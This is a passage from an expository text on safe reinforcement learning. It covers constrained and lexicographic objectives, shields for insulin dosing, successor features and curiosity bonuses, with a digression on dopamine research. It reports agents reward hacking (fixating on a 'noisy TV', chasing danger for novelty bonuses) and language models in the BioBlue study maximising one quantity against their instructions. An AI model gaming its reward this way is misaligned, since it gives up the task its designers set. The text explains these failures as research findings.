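| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
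| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| Lagrangian with a tail-risk limit | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Remaining budget in the state | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

CPO reduced the mean cost slightly but did nothing for the worst episodes. With the tail-risk limit, most episodes had no cost, but a few were still bad. Adding the budget to the state nearly eliminated costs and reduced the reward by only about 5%. That method's developers ran the comparison, so the size of its advantage may not carry over to other tasks. Even so, the results show that a method can lower the mean cost without improving the worst episodes.

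### Putting one objective first

A designer who doesn't know what level of safety is possible can't choose a sensible safety threshold. A lexicographic method doesn't need one, because it makes the agent as safe as possible and uses reward only to choose between equally safe policies.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents two kinds of algorithm that can rank safety strictly above reward. The first learns a separate value for each objective. In each state, it keeps only the actions whose safety value is within a small tolerance τ of the best, then picks the one with the highest reward value. The second optimises safety first, then improves reward while using a Lagrangian weight to keep safety from falling noticeably below the level already reached.

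Under this rule, the delivery robot would stay idle. In an unpredictable world, almost every action changes the risk a little, so two actions rarely carry exactly the same risk and the second objective hardly ever matters.

The tolerance is meant to prevent this. Suppose three actions have safety values of −0.02, −0.05 and −1, and reward values of 0, 8 and 10. With no tolerance, the agent takes the first action and gets a reward of 0. With a tolerance of 0.05, it takes the second and gets 8. But the agent can use the tolerance again at every step. Skalse and colleagues prove that the total loss of safety is at most τ/(1 − γ), which is 5 for a tolerance τ of 0.05 and a γ of 0.99. A tolerance therefore brings back the trade-off that the strict priority was supposed to remove, and makes it harder to see than a budget does.

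Their experiments showed this problem. In a grid world where one move in ten went in a random direction, the value-based algorithm was the safest of those tested but earned no reward. The other two lexicographic algorithms were about as safe as most of the constrained methods and earned more. In a third task, driving through a busy junction, every algorithm crashed about as often as an agent that acted at random, but the lexicographic agents still got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, but most people would rather a car that can't learn to avoid collisions didn't drive at all.

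Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, work out how large a single penalty must be to replace a strict priority on safety when entering an unsafe state ends the episode:

penalty = (lowest reward − highest reward) × D/C

D is the longest average time an episode can take to end. C measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely, and is 1 when nothing is random. If rewards range from −1 to 10, D is 20 and C is 1, the penalty is −220. A loophole that gives a reward of 50 in one step would make the penalty −1,020. The algorithm therefore estimates the penalty from the highest and lowest values so far, and increases it as the agent finds larger rewards. In simulated navigation tasks, agents trained this way learned to reach the goal safely, while CPO and a Lagrangian method with a budget of zero often failed to avoid the hazards.

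This weakens the case for a separate cost signal, since a single well-chosen reward signal did better than separate reward and cost signals. But someone still has to tell the agent which states are unsafe, and for many harms that is the difficult part.

### Thresholds when outcomes are random

Thresholded lexicographic ordering is a compromise between a constraint and a strict priority. The first objective takes priority only until it reaches a set level, after which the agent pursues the second. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) show in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* that this method can go wrong even in a tiny problem.

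A spaceship has to deliver goods to another planet and return with the payment. On each leg it can take an indirect route, which is slow but always safe, a direct route, which succeeds 90% of the time, or a teleporter, which is instant but succeeds only 85% of the time. The designer wants at least 88% of missions to succeed and, given that, the shortest average time. Three plans meet the threshold:

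| Way out | Way back | Missions that succeed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Indirect | 90% | 14.5 |
| Indirect | Direct | 90% | 19.9 |
| Indirect | Indirect | 100% | 22 |

The first plan is the best, but the agent learned it in only one of 20 training runs. In 13 runs it learned the second. When the ship is ready to return, the direct route has a 90% chance of success, which is above the 88% threshold, and it is faster than the indirect route. So the agent plans to return directly, and then has to take the slow route out to keep the overall success rate above the threshold. It chooses the return route without counting the missions that failed before reaching the second planet. Ordinary Q-learning can ignore those missions, but they matter when the threshold applies to the average over all missions.

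Chance also made the agent's choices unstable. Going direct both ways succeeds only 81% of the time, but after a few lucky missions the agent's estimate could rise above 88%, making this plan look best. A small error leads to an only slightly worse choice under a weighted sum, but can lead to a completely different plan when there is a hard threshold. When Ding and colleagues gradually lowered the learning rate, the agent became stable, but it chose the second plan in all 20 runs.

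With a penalty for losing the ship and a falling learning rate, the agent found the best plan every time. The penalty alone worked in half the runs, and in none after the researchers added one more stop to the route. The agent also succeeded every time if it committed to a whole plan before departure and the learning rate fell. Choosing among whole plans is practical with two decisions and nine possible plans, but ten decisions would give 59,049 plans. Ding and colleagues suggest trying methods that adjust the whole policy at once, although these usually produce policies that act partly at random.

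### Protecting the worst-served objective

Instead of always putting the same objective first, a designer can favour whichever one is doing worst. The simplest rule is to maximise the lowest score. Ding and colleagues mention two softer rules from research on fairness. Nash social welfare multiplies the scores together, and the generalised Gini index is a weighted sum that gives the largest weight to the lowest score. Here is how the rules rate three outcomes for two objectives:

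| Rule | (9, 1) | (4, 4) | (20, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 8 | 23 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Product | 9 | 16 | 60 |
| 0.7 × lowest + 0.3 × highest | 3.4 | 4 | 8.1 |

Every rule except the sum ranks (4, 4) above (9, 1). But the lowest-score rule also ranks (4, 4) above (20, 3), giving up 16 points on one objective for one point on the other. The softer rules rank (20, 3) higher.

Roland Pihlakas and colleagues have proposed soft rules of this kind for AI safety, partly inspired by homeostasis. These rules pass each objective through a curve before adding them up, so that further gains count for less and less while growing losses count for more and more. For example, a gain of x could count as ln(1 + x) and a loss of x as 1 − eˣ. The delivery robot's policy A, with its loophole, would then score 3.9 − 53.6 = −49.7, and B would score 1.9 − 1.7 = 0.2. The robot would therefore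 choose the careful policy, B, even if the loophole brought a much larger gain.

The result depends heavily on the units. If the designer measured harm in units ten times as large, A would score 3.4 and B 1.8, so the robot would rush. A designer who uses such a curve still has to decide how much harm is serious, as they would with a budget.

The homeostatic reward of Keramati and Gutkin works similarly, and it penalises excess as well as shortage. Pihlakas and a colleague tested whether language models behave like this in *BioBlue* (2025), using long, simple simulations in which the model has to keep quantities near a target or balance several objectives. The models often did well at first, then began to maximise one quantity without limit and neglect the rest. They did this even though they seemed to understand the instructions, so describing balanced objectives to a model doesn't ensure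 that it will keep to them.

### Constraints outside the training conditions

The cost signal and λ shape a policy during training, but the trained policy usually contains no budget, and nothing checks whether it is still within the limit. If the situation changes, the agent may keep behaving in the way that used to be safe. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) lists several possible causes, including too little exploration in training and changes in the effects of the same actions.

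In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used simulated diabetes patients to test whether policies that are safe in training stay safe with new patients. The agent recommended insulin doses and meals to keep blood sugar in a healthy range. Patients responded differently to insulin and food, and the agent couldn't observe these differences directly. Kwon and colleagues trained eight algorithms, including CPO and a Lagrangian method, for three age groups and three kinds of patient: type 1 diabetics with an insulin pump, and type 2 diabetics with and without one. For all eight algorithms, policies that had met their constraints in training frequently violated safety limits with new patients.

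This resembles the CoinRun failure, except that the agent lost a limit instead of a goal. The constraint was correct for the patients in training, and the agent learned doses that suited them.

They then added a shield, a separate program that checks the agent's recommendations while it is in use. The shield predicts each patient's blood sugar from their recent history and makes the agent less likely to choose an action that would lead to an unsafe level. With CPO and the Lagrangian method, the shield increased the time patients spent in the healthy range by 13–14%.

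The shield makes dangerous recommendations less likely but doesn't rule them out. Its predictions are unreliable when blood sugar is already low, so between 60 and 80 mg/dL the system uses the original policy alone. But blood sugar below 70 already counts as too low, so between 60 and 70 the patient is in danger and the shield does nothing. Below 60, a fixed rule blocks insulin and recommends sugar.

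Other recent results are more encouraging. *Guardian* (2025) reports that its method of keeping safety separate from exploration performed better than a Lagrangian baseline in tests near the boundary between safe and unsafe situations. Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation and used them without further training on a real humanoid robot and a small drone, which flew between its waypoints without collisions. However, it is easier to make a simulator resemble one particular drone than to make it cover every patient.

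Designers can also test a finished policy on new episodes, which is the approach in *Scenario Generation*. If a policy gets through 300 independent episodes without a violation, they can be 95% confident that it violates the limit in fewer than 1% of episodes. This holds only if the episodes in actual use come from the same range of situations as the test episodes.

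## Successor features: learning predictions first and choosing the reward weights later

An agent trained with a budget, a penalty or a set of weights learns a policy that suits those numbers. If its owner later wants a different trade-off, the agent usually has to learn again. Successor features can avoid much of this relearning. The agent learns to predict the results of its behaviour, such as how many parcels it will deliver and how many people it will startle, and somebody decides afterwards how much each result is worth.

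### From future states to future features

The idea began with the successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993. For each state s, the agent predicts how often it will visit every state s̃ if it follows its policy, with later visits counting for less. If M(s, s̃) is this prediction and R(s̃) is the reward in s̃, the value of s is

V(s) = Σ M(s, s̃)R(s̃)

In the arena without a monster, a mouse in the doorway will be midway after one step and at the water after two. With a discount factor of 0.9, it predicts 1 visit to midway and 0.9 visits to the water. If water is worth 10, the doorway is worth 9, as it was for the ordinary critic. But if the mouse has just drunk and water is worth only 4, the doorway's value falls to 3.6 without any new trials.

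*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) lists three limits of this method. The predictions hold for only one policy, the agent needs a finite list of states, and the predictions become wrong if the same actions start to lead to different states.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need for a list of states. Their agent describes each step by a few features, φ, and predicts the discounted total of each feature:

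ψ(s, a) = average of φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …

The subscripts number the steps after the agent takes action a in state s. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r = φ·w, where the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Then

Q(s, a) = average of r₁ + γr₂ + … = (average of φ₁ + γφ₂ + …)·w = ψ(s, a)·w

The weights w factor out of the sum because they are the same at every step. The agent can therefore learn ψ without knowing w, and compute the value of any action once it has w.

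It learns ψ by temporal-difference learning, with features in place of rewards:

δ = φ + γψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a)

This error is a vector, with one number for each feature. Suppose an agent predicts 8 units of water and 1 of fright. The next step brings no water and 0.3 units of fright, and from there the agent predicts 10 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the error is (0 + 9 − 8, 0.3 + 0.9 − 1) = (1, 0.2). If one unit of fright offsets five units of water, the two errors cancel out, and a critic that learned only from the total would learn nothing from this step, while the agent with successor features would correct both predictions.

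This is the same as training one critic per feature to evaluate the same policy. Reward Bases, the model of salt appetite described earlier, is a similar method that needs less computation. It makes predictions only about types of reward, while successor features can also cover things that nobody values yet.

### Reusing old policies for new goals

New weights change which policy is best, but each ψ describes the results of a policy the agent has already learned. Barreto and colleagues therefore have the agent store several policies, each with its own ψ. When new weights arrive, it calculates the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value:

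π(s) = the action a with the highest ψᵢ(s, a)·w for any stored policy i

They call this generalised policy improvement.

Imagine a delivery robot with two features, parcels delivered and encounters with people. It has learned one policy by maximising parcels and another by maximising encounters. The owner first wants publicity and gives encounters most of the weight. After some complaints, the owner decides to treat each encounter as a harm:

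| Weights | Parcel policy (8, 1) | Encounter policy (2, 6) | Back-street policy (6, 0), never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.8) | 2.4 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| (1, −5) | 3 | −28 | 6 |

The robot switches from the encounter policy to the parcel policy without further training. But the best policy under the new weights would use the back streets and avoid people altogether. Neither training task rewarded this, and the robot only considers departing from its learned policies one step at a time, so it may never find the back-street route.

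Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is at least as good as the best stored policy if the predictions are exact. If the predicted values are wrong by up to ε, the combined policy can be worse by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) applies the same rule to vector rewards, where the guarantee holds for any weights.

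The combined policy can also score higher than every stored policy. With weights (1, 1), the robot starts with the parcel policy, which scores 9, while the encounter policy scores 8. Once the robot has delivered most of the parcels, the encounter policy may have the higher predicted score from that point, so the robot switches and earns reward from both parcels and encounters.

The rule also keeps the agent from waiting forever, as an agent with two separate critics does, because it evaluates each stored policy as a whole. Waiting and then taking A is worth 0.9, and so is waiting and then taking B, so the agent takes a reward immediately, which is worth 1.

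A second theorem limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible policy. With exact predictions, the loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (largest size of φ) × (distance from w to the nearest weights used in training)

If the robot trained on (1, 0) and (0, 1), γ is 0.9 and φ is never larger than 1, the limit for new weights of (0.9, 0.1) is about 2.8. For (1, −5) it is 100, which is too large to guarantee much. Barreto and colleagues suggest training on weights spread over the whole range that might come up later. A designer should include negative weights for anything that might turn out to be harmful.

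In a test of the method, an agent moved through a simulated building with four rooms, picking up objects of three kinds on its way to a goal. The value of each kind changed every 20,000 steps, which started a new task, and there were 250 tasks. The average return with successor features was more than twice that of an earlier method for reusing policies, which itself earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. Agents that learned their own features during the first 20 tasks did well sooner than an agent given features that matched the rewards exactly, perhaps because the learned features were active more of the time and so gave more feedback.

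In another test, a simulated robotic arm trained on four of 12 target positions. As it learned each one, it also improved on the eight targets it had never trained on. However, its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so its designers had already specified what it should predict for the other eight.

### Agents that accept a new reward without training

Choosing features is the hard part. Carvalho and colleagues report that researchers have designed them by hand in most work. Forward-backward representations learn them instead. As *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, they split the prediction of how much the agent will visit a future state s⁺ into two lists of numbers:

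m(s, a, s⁺) = F(s, a)·B(s⁺)

The forward part, F, describes where the policy leads from here, and the backward part, B, describes s⁺ as a destination. The value of an action for any reward r is then

Q(s, a) = Σ m(s, a, s⁺)r(s⁺) = F(s, a)·Σ r(s⁺)B(s⁺) = F(s, a)·z

So z, the sum of the destinations' descriptions weighted by their rewards, serves as the reward weights w. Suppose the description B is (1, 0) for the kitchen and (0, 1) for the stairs. If the kitchen has a reward of 2 and the stairs −4, then z = (2, −4), and an action with F = (3, 0.5) is worth 3 × 2 + 0.5 × (−4) = 4.

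The agent learns a family of policies, one for each z. Because F depends on the policy, it takes z as an input. Training covers a wide range of goals, so the agent relies less on a few stored policies than the delivery robot did.

Researchers call agents of this kind behavioural foundation models. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines one as an agent that trains on experience without rewards and can then produce a nearly optimal policy for many rewards without more learning or planning. *BFM-Zero* (2025) built one for a humanoid robot, using unrewarded practice in a simulator and recordings of human movement. The user can give the controller a reward to maximise or a movement to follow without retraining it.

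This flexibility costs some performance. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) found that forward-backward agents reached about 85% of the performance of agents trained directly on each task, if the data they learned from were varied enough. Recent work has looked for the causes of such gaps:

- *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that biased value estimates can leave an agent merely imitating the behaviour in its training data. More expressive networks for F and B gave better results than the original ones.
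- *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) avoids long-range predictions when learning the features, because errors in them make training difficult. It trains a network to predict only its own description of the next state. The network can make this too easy by describing all states alike, but a penalty for overlapping descriptions prevents that, and the results rival those of the more complex methods.
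- *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) extends the method to agents that can't observe everything relevant about their situation, as most robots can't.

If the agent's first attempt at the new task isn't good enough, it can practise. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes work in which such agents adapted quickly with little extra experience. For a robot in use, though, practising brings back some of the risks of learning by trial and error.

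### Do people and animals learn this way?

Carvalho and colleagues describe an experiment by Momennejad and colleagues (2017) that distinguishes successor predictions from ordinary planning. People learned that one two-step path ended in $10 and another in $1. The experimenters then changed the second half of both paths without showing the starting points again. For some people they swapped the prizes, and for others they swapped which ending each path led to. Either way, the starting point that had led to $1 was now the better choice.

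A planner should cope equally well with both changes. Someone who relied on successor predictions would adapt to the swapped prizes but not to the swapped endings, because their old predictions of where each path ends would be wrong. People coped with both changes to some extent but did better with the swapped prizes, which suggests they used a mixture of the two methods. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* proposes that the brain could also update successor predictions by replaying memories, so some of the success with the swapped endings may not come from planning.

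People may also miss good options, much as the delivery robot does. *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* (Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 38 people chose between four cities, each with a fixed collection of three kinds of gem. The price of each kind changed from trial to trial. During training, two of the cities were always the best choices. In the test, new prices made the other two best, but people still chose one of the earlier two 69% of the time. When they did, they picked the better of that pair 93% of the time. Activity in visual and prefrontal regions also contained traces of the old solutions during the test.

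Generalised policy improvement predicts this if people remember only their successful policies. But the best city paid only $10 or $20 more than the better of the trained cities, so some people may have decided that working out the alternatives wasn't worth the effort.

#### A vector of dopamine errors

Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman (2018) proposed that dopamine cells carry the vector error used to learn successor features. Reward would be one of the features, and the classic reward error would be one entry in the vector. Carvalho and colleagues explain that this would account for the cells' response when a reward's flavour changes but its value does not, for some of the variety among dopamine cells, and for experiments in which switching the cells on or off changed learning that involved no reward. The proposal also fits the recordings of errors about neutral cues described earlier.

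The theory requires the cells to signal which prediction was wrong. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, looked for this signal in 30 probable dopamine cells from seven rats. The rats drank grape or tropical punch, which they liked equally, and the experimenters sometimes switched the flavour. Individual cells fired more after a switch but responded almost identically to both flavours. The pattern across all 30 cells revealed the flavour, but only for drops whose flavour had changed and only in the early trials after the change, so the cells were not simply signalling the taste. In brain scans of 23 people, midbrain activity identified an unexpected food odour as sweet or savoury about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

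These results show that the information is present, but not that the rest of the brain uses it. Dopamine fibres also spread so widely that it is hard to see how each error could reach the right connections. *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* found that, in a simulated network, such diffuse wiring could in principle deliver a usable vector of errors.

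Akam and Walton (2021), in *What is dopamine doing in model-based reinforcement learning?*, describe a simpler alternative, in which dopamine carries the ordinary reward error plus a surprise signal. The surprise signal would not have to identify what was unexpected, because other regions could do that. It could also explain the responses to neutral cues, since a cue that follows the wrong partner is surprising. It does not obviously explain the flavour patterns, unless they are a by-product that downstream regions don't use.

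An experiment by the same researchers makes it more plausible that the brain can learn what to expect without dopamine as a teaching signal. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) gave mice a task in which each reward was a clue to the task's hidden state. Rewards strongly influenced the mice's next choices, but switching dopamine cells on or off at the moment of the outcome did not. The researchers reproduced this result with a model in which the cortex learns by predicting what it will observe, while the basal ganglia learn values from reward errors. Dopamine might still have helped the mice learn the structure of the task earlier.

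Some evidence counts against both accounts. *Neural Representation of Costs and Rewards in Decision Making* describes an experiment in which monkeys usually received either one or three drops of juice. On rare occasions they received two drops, which matched the average, so the reward was surprising without being better or worse than expected. The researchers found a response to this kind of surprise in the lateral prefrontal cortex, but not in the striatum or the ventral tegmental area.

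I think there is fairly good evidence that dopamine responds to more than reward, but still little evidence that the brain uses it as a vector error for successor features. Much of the support comes from Schoenbaum's laboratory and its collaborators, so replications by other groups would be valuable.

### What changeable goals mean for safety

Successor features have a safety advantage when the first choice of weights is wrong. The delivery robot's owner could respond to the complaints immediately instead of leaving the robot in use while a new version trained. The owner could also see beforehand that the parcel policy involves about one encounter and the encounter policy about six.

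Those predictions describe the stored policies, however, and may not describe what the robot will do when it switches between them. Suppose one policy brings 8 units of reward and 1 of harm, another brings 6 and 2, and a unit of harm cancels a unit of reward. If the robot completes most of the first policy and then switches to the second, it could get up to 14 units of reward and do up to 3 of harm. That total would score 11, compared with 7 or 4 for either policy alone, but it includes more harm than was predicted for either one. The theorem guarantees that the weighted total will be at least as good as either policy's, but it doesn't limit any single feature.

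Whoever sets the weights controls what the agent does. If someone changes the weights from (1, −5) to (1, 5), by mistake or on purpose, the parcel policy scores 13 and the encounter policy scores 32, so the robot starts seeking out the people it was supposed to avoid. An agent that can predict a harm well enough to avoid it can often use the same predictions to cause it. An attacker would need to retrain an ordinary agent, which takes time and may attract notice, but can redirect this one by changing a single number. The weights therefore need at least as much protection as the training process, and new weights need testing before use.

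In some designs, a learned policy sets the weights instead of a person. Carvalho and colleagues describe the Option Keyboard, in which this policy chooses new weights in each state. This helps because a task may call for approaching something at one time and avoiding it at another. However, a designer who wants to know what the agent is pursuing then has to understand that policy.

Correct weights also don't help if the predictions are wrong. An agent trained on the original CoinRun levels could learn to predict a coin whenever it runs to the right. Even with a weight of 1 on coins and 0 on everything else, it would still run past a coin that had been moved.

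The most serious problem is that the features may leave out something that matters. If the robot has no feature for broken vases, no choice of w can make it avoid breaking them. Learning the features doesn't necessarily help, because they are often trained to predict the rewards of the training tasks. If none of those tasks penalised breakages, this training doesn't push the features to represent them. A forward-backward agent can be given a penalty for broken vases, but if B represents a room almost identically whether the vase is broken or intact, the penalty will apply to both cases alike.

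*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) proves that an agent can still have some performance guarantee when its features can't fully express the new reward. The guarantee weakens as the mismatch grows, and it requires someone to have written down the right reward. Designers who discover that breakages were left out can add a feature for them, but the agent then has to learn to predict breakages from experience, and may need a new policy if all its stored policies break vases.

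## What goes wrong when curiosity bonuses are added to task reward

An agent learns only from the situations it reaches, and a rare task reward gives it little reason to reach new ones. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested agents in a simulated maze of nine rooms, where the only task reward was in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on this reward alone never found it, but those also rewarded for surprising events usually learned to reach it every time.

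The extra reward is a curiosity bonus, and designers usually add it to the task reward:

r = task reward + β × bonus

The weight β sets how much the bonus counts. Designers add the bonus only to help the agent find the task reward. But the agent maximises the sum of task reward and weighted bonus, so it will give up task reward whenever it can gain more from the bonus.

### Four kinds of bonus

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state. A common choice is 1/√n for the nth visit, which gives 1 for the first visit and 0.1 for the hundredth. This fails in a video game, where almost every screen differs from all earlier ones in some detail. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe a substitute called the pseudo-count. A program estimates how probable the current screen is, learns from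 that screen once more, and estimates again. If the first estimate is ρ and the second is ρ′, then

pseudo-count = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If one more look raises the estimate from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is about 2, so the screen is nearly new. If it raises the estimate only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196.

Another kind of bonus is the agent's error in predicting the result of its action. Predicting every pixel works badly, probably because small irrelevant details dominate the error, so most versions predict a shorter description of the screen. One way to get such a description is to train a network to infer the agent's action from the screens before and after it. This encourages the network to ignore anything the agent can't affect.

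*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced random network distillation, which uses two networks. The first has random settings that never change. The second learns to predict the first one's output for each screen the agent sees, and its error is the bonus. The output means nothing, but the error is large for unfamiliar screens and shrinks as they become familiar.

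An information-gain bonus rewards the agent for how much an observation changes its beliefs. Suppose an agent watches coin tosses and starts by giving heads a probability of 1/2. If the first toss is heads, it might raise this to 2/3, for an information gain of about 0.06. After 100 tosses, half of them heads, another head raises the probability only from 0.500 to 0.505, for a gain of about 0.00005. A bonus for surprise, −ln(probability), would still be about 0.69 for every toss, because the agent can never predict the coin.

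### Attraction to noise

The coin is a version of what researchers call the noisy TV problem. Suppose an agent finds a TV that shows random pictures, and its weighted bonus for watching is 0.05 per step for ever. With γ = 0.99, watching is worth

0.05 + 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.99² × 0.05 + … = 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5

If finishing the task gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, the agent gets more reward by watching the TV. Even if it could return to the TV afterwards, it would leave to collect that reward only if the goal were within about ten steps. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) calls watching the TV reward hacking, which seems right. The paper explains that the designer uses prediction error as a proxy for the value of new information, but the TV produces endless error and no useful information.

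In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues put a TV in their maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. The researchers built this test because they had not noticed the problem in ordinary games.

It did appear in their next set of experiments. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross many rooms full of traps, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The researchers made the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action, so an agent standing near a doorway couldn't tell which room it would be in next. The agent with a prediction-error bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms. These are the average final scores in six games where rewards are hard to find:

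| Game | Task reward only | Prediction error | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the prediction-error bonus was worse than no bonus. Random network distillation avoided the doorway trap because it trains a network to predict a fixed network's output for a screen, rather than what happens next. That output is always the same for the same screen, so the predicting network can learn it.

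This protects the agent from random events, but not from screens that show something new every time. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested this with an agent learning to predict a grid of 900 squares. Half of the squares behaved predictably, and the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. When random network distillation received only the agent's location, the final error on the predictable squares was 2.2. When it received the patterns themselves, the agent learned very little about the predictable squares. The error there was 6.8, close to the lowest possible error on the random squares, 7.1.

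Other fixes have similar gaps. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), descriptions of what the agent sees that leave out whatever it can't affect stop working once the agent has a remote control, because the random pictures then depend on its actions. An older method rewards the agent only while its prediction errors are shrinking. This solves the TV problem in principle, but Burda and colleagues note that such bonuses tend to take too much computation to use on a large scale.

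### Bonuses that last too long or change the best policy

Even without a random TV, a curiosity bonus can draw an agent toward danger. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull and stepped between laser gates. They suggest that because dangerous situations are hard to reach and survive, the agent has seen fewer of them, so they still earn a bonus. Mice are wary of strange objects, but an agent with a novelty bonus will be wary only if the task reward teaches it to be.

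Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, built a simple map to show how a bonus can change which policy is best. The agent earned a reward of 1 for every step it spent at a spot near the top. A corridor at the bottom contained coloured dots that moved to new random positions in every episode, so they never became entirely familiar. An agent given a random network distillation bonus tended to explore the corridor and did worse than an agent with no bonus.

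In games, the bonus often rewards the same behavior as the task. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone, and in about 75% of the Atari games these agents scored higher than an agent that acted at random. In Breakout, for example, breaking more bricks produces more complicated patterns, while losing brings back the familiar opening screen. The researchers suggest that curiosity raises scores because game designers lead players from one new thing to the next. Nobody designed hospitals or warehouses to reward curiosity, which is a reason not to expect the same overlap there. There were exceptions even among the games, such as Ice Hockey, where the curious agent did worse than the random one.

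### Forgotten frontiers

Even a bonus that fades as intended can fail, because the agent may use it up before it has finished exploring. Suppose two long corridors lead from a hall. The agent explores the first third of the left corridor, then wanders into the right one and follows it to the end. It has already used up the bonus near the entrance to the left corridor. Exploring the rest of that corridor would still earn a bonus, but there is none left along the way to lead the agent there, and its network may have forgotten how to get there. *First return, then explore* (2020) calls this problem detachment.

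*Go-Explore* (2019) replaces the fading bonus with an archive of interestingly different states and how the agent reached them. The agent picks a state from the archive, returns to it without exploring on the way, and explores from there. Ali Taïga and colleagues cite a score of about 400,000 for this approach in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with about 14,000 for earlier agents that completed the first level, although the training conditions differed.

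Bonuses also do little to help an agent learn plans that require giving up immediate reward. To finish the first level, the player must leave easier doors shut and save two of the four keys for the last two doors. Opening an easier door immediately brings both task reward and a novelty bonus. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving the keys was too small to outweigh these rewards, so their agent finished the level only occasionally.

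### Does a bonus help on average?

Results on the game Montezuma's Revenge made curiosity bonuses look better than they were. Ali Taïga and colleagues added several bonuses to the same strong learning program and compared them with a very simple method, in which the agent takes a random action 1% of the time after an early period of more random play. In Montezuma's Revenge, the best bonuses reached about 5,000 points and clearly beat the simple method. In six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, the bonuses and the simple method showed no visible difference, and in Gravitar the simple method was better.

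Across 60 Atari games, the bonuses raised scores in a few and lowered them by about as much in others. They weren't more helpful in the games where exploration was hardest. This conclusion didn't change when the settings were chosen on five other games, or when agents had five times as much training on the hard games. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that the learning program already replayed rare, important events from memory many times, so a bonus that sent the agent back to them was less useful.

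Chen and colleagues reached a similar result with a different learning program. Across 61 games, an agent with random network distillation had a 49% chance of outscoring one with task reward alone.

One difficulty is choosing β. The values that worked best for Ali Taïga and colleagues in Montezuma's Revenge ranged from 0.00005 for random network distillation to 0.1 for one of the pseudo-counts. Some of this 2,000-fold range only reflects the bonuses' different units. Even with a single bonus, however, Chen and colleagues found that no weight worked well in every game. Making the bonus about as large as the task reward greatly improved the score in James Bond but reduced it in Yars' Revenge. The right weight was also hard to guess, since a large bonus beat a small one in James Bond even though researchers consider that game easy to explore.

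### Repairs that cancel the bonus

One repair gives the agent a bonus that cannot change which policy is best. It starts from a potential Φ, a number for each state, and pays the agent for changes in it:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose Φ is 0 in the hall and 10 in the cellar, and γ is 0.9. Walking down to the cellar pays 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Walking back up pays 0 − 10 = −10, which counts as −9 because it comes one step later. The round trip earns nothing, so the agent can't profit from going up and down. Over a whole episode, all the terms in the middle cancel:

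F₁ + γF₂ + … + γᴺ⁻¹F_N = γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the potential is zero at the end, the total depends only on where the agent started, whatever it did in between.

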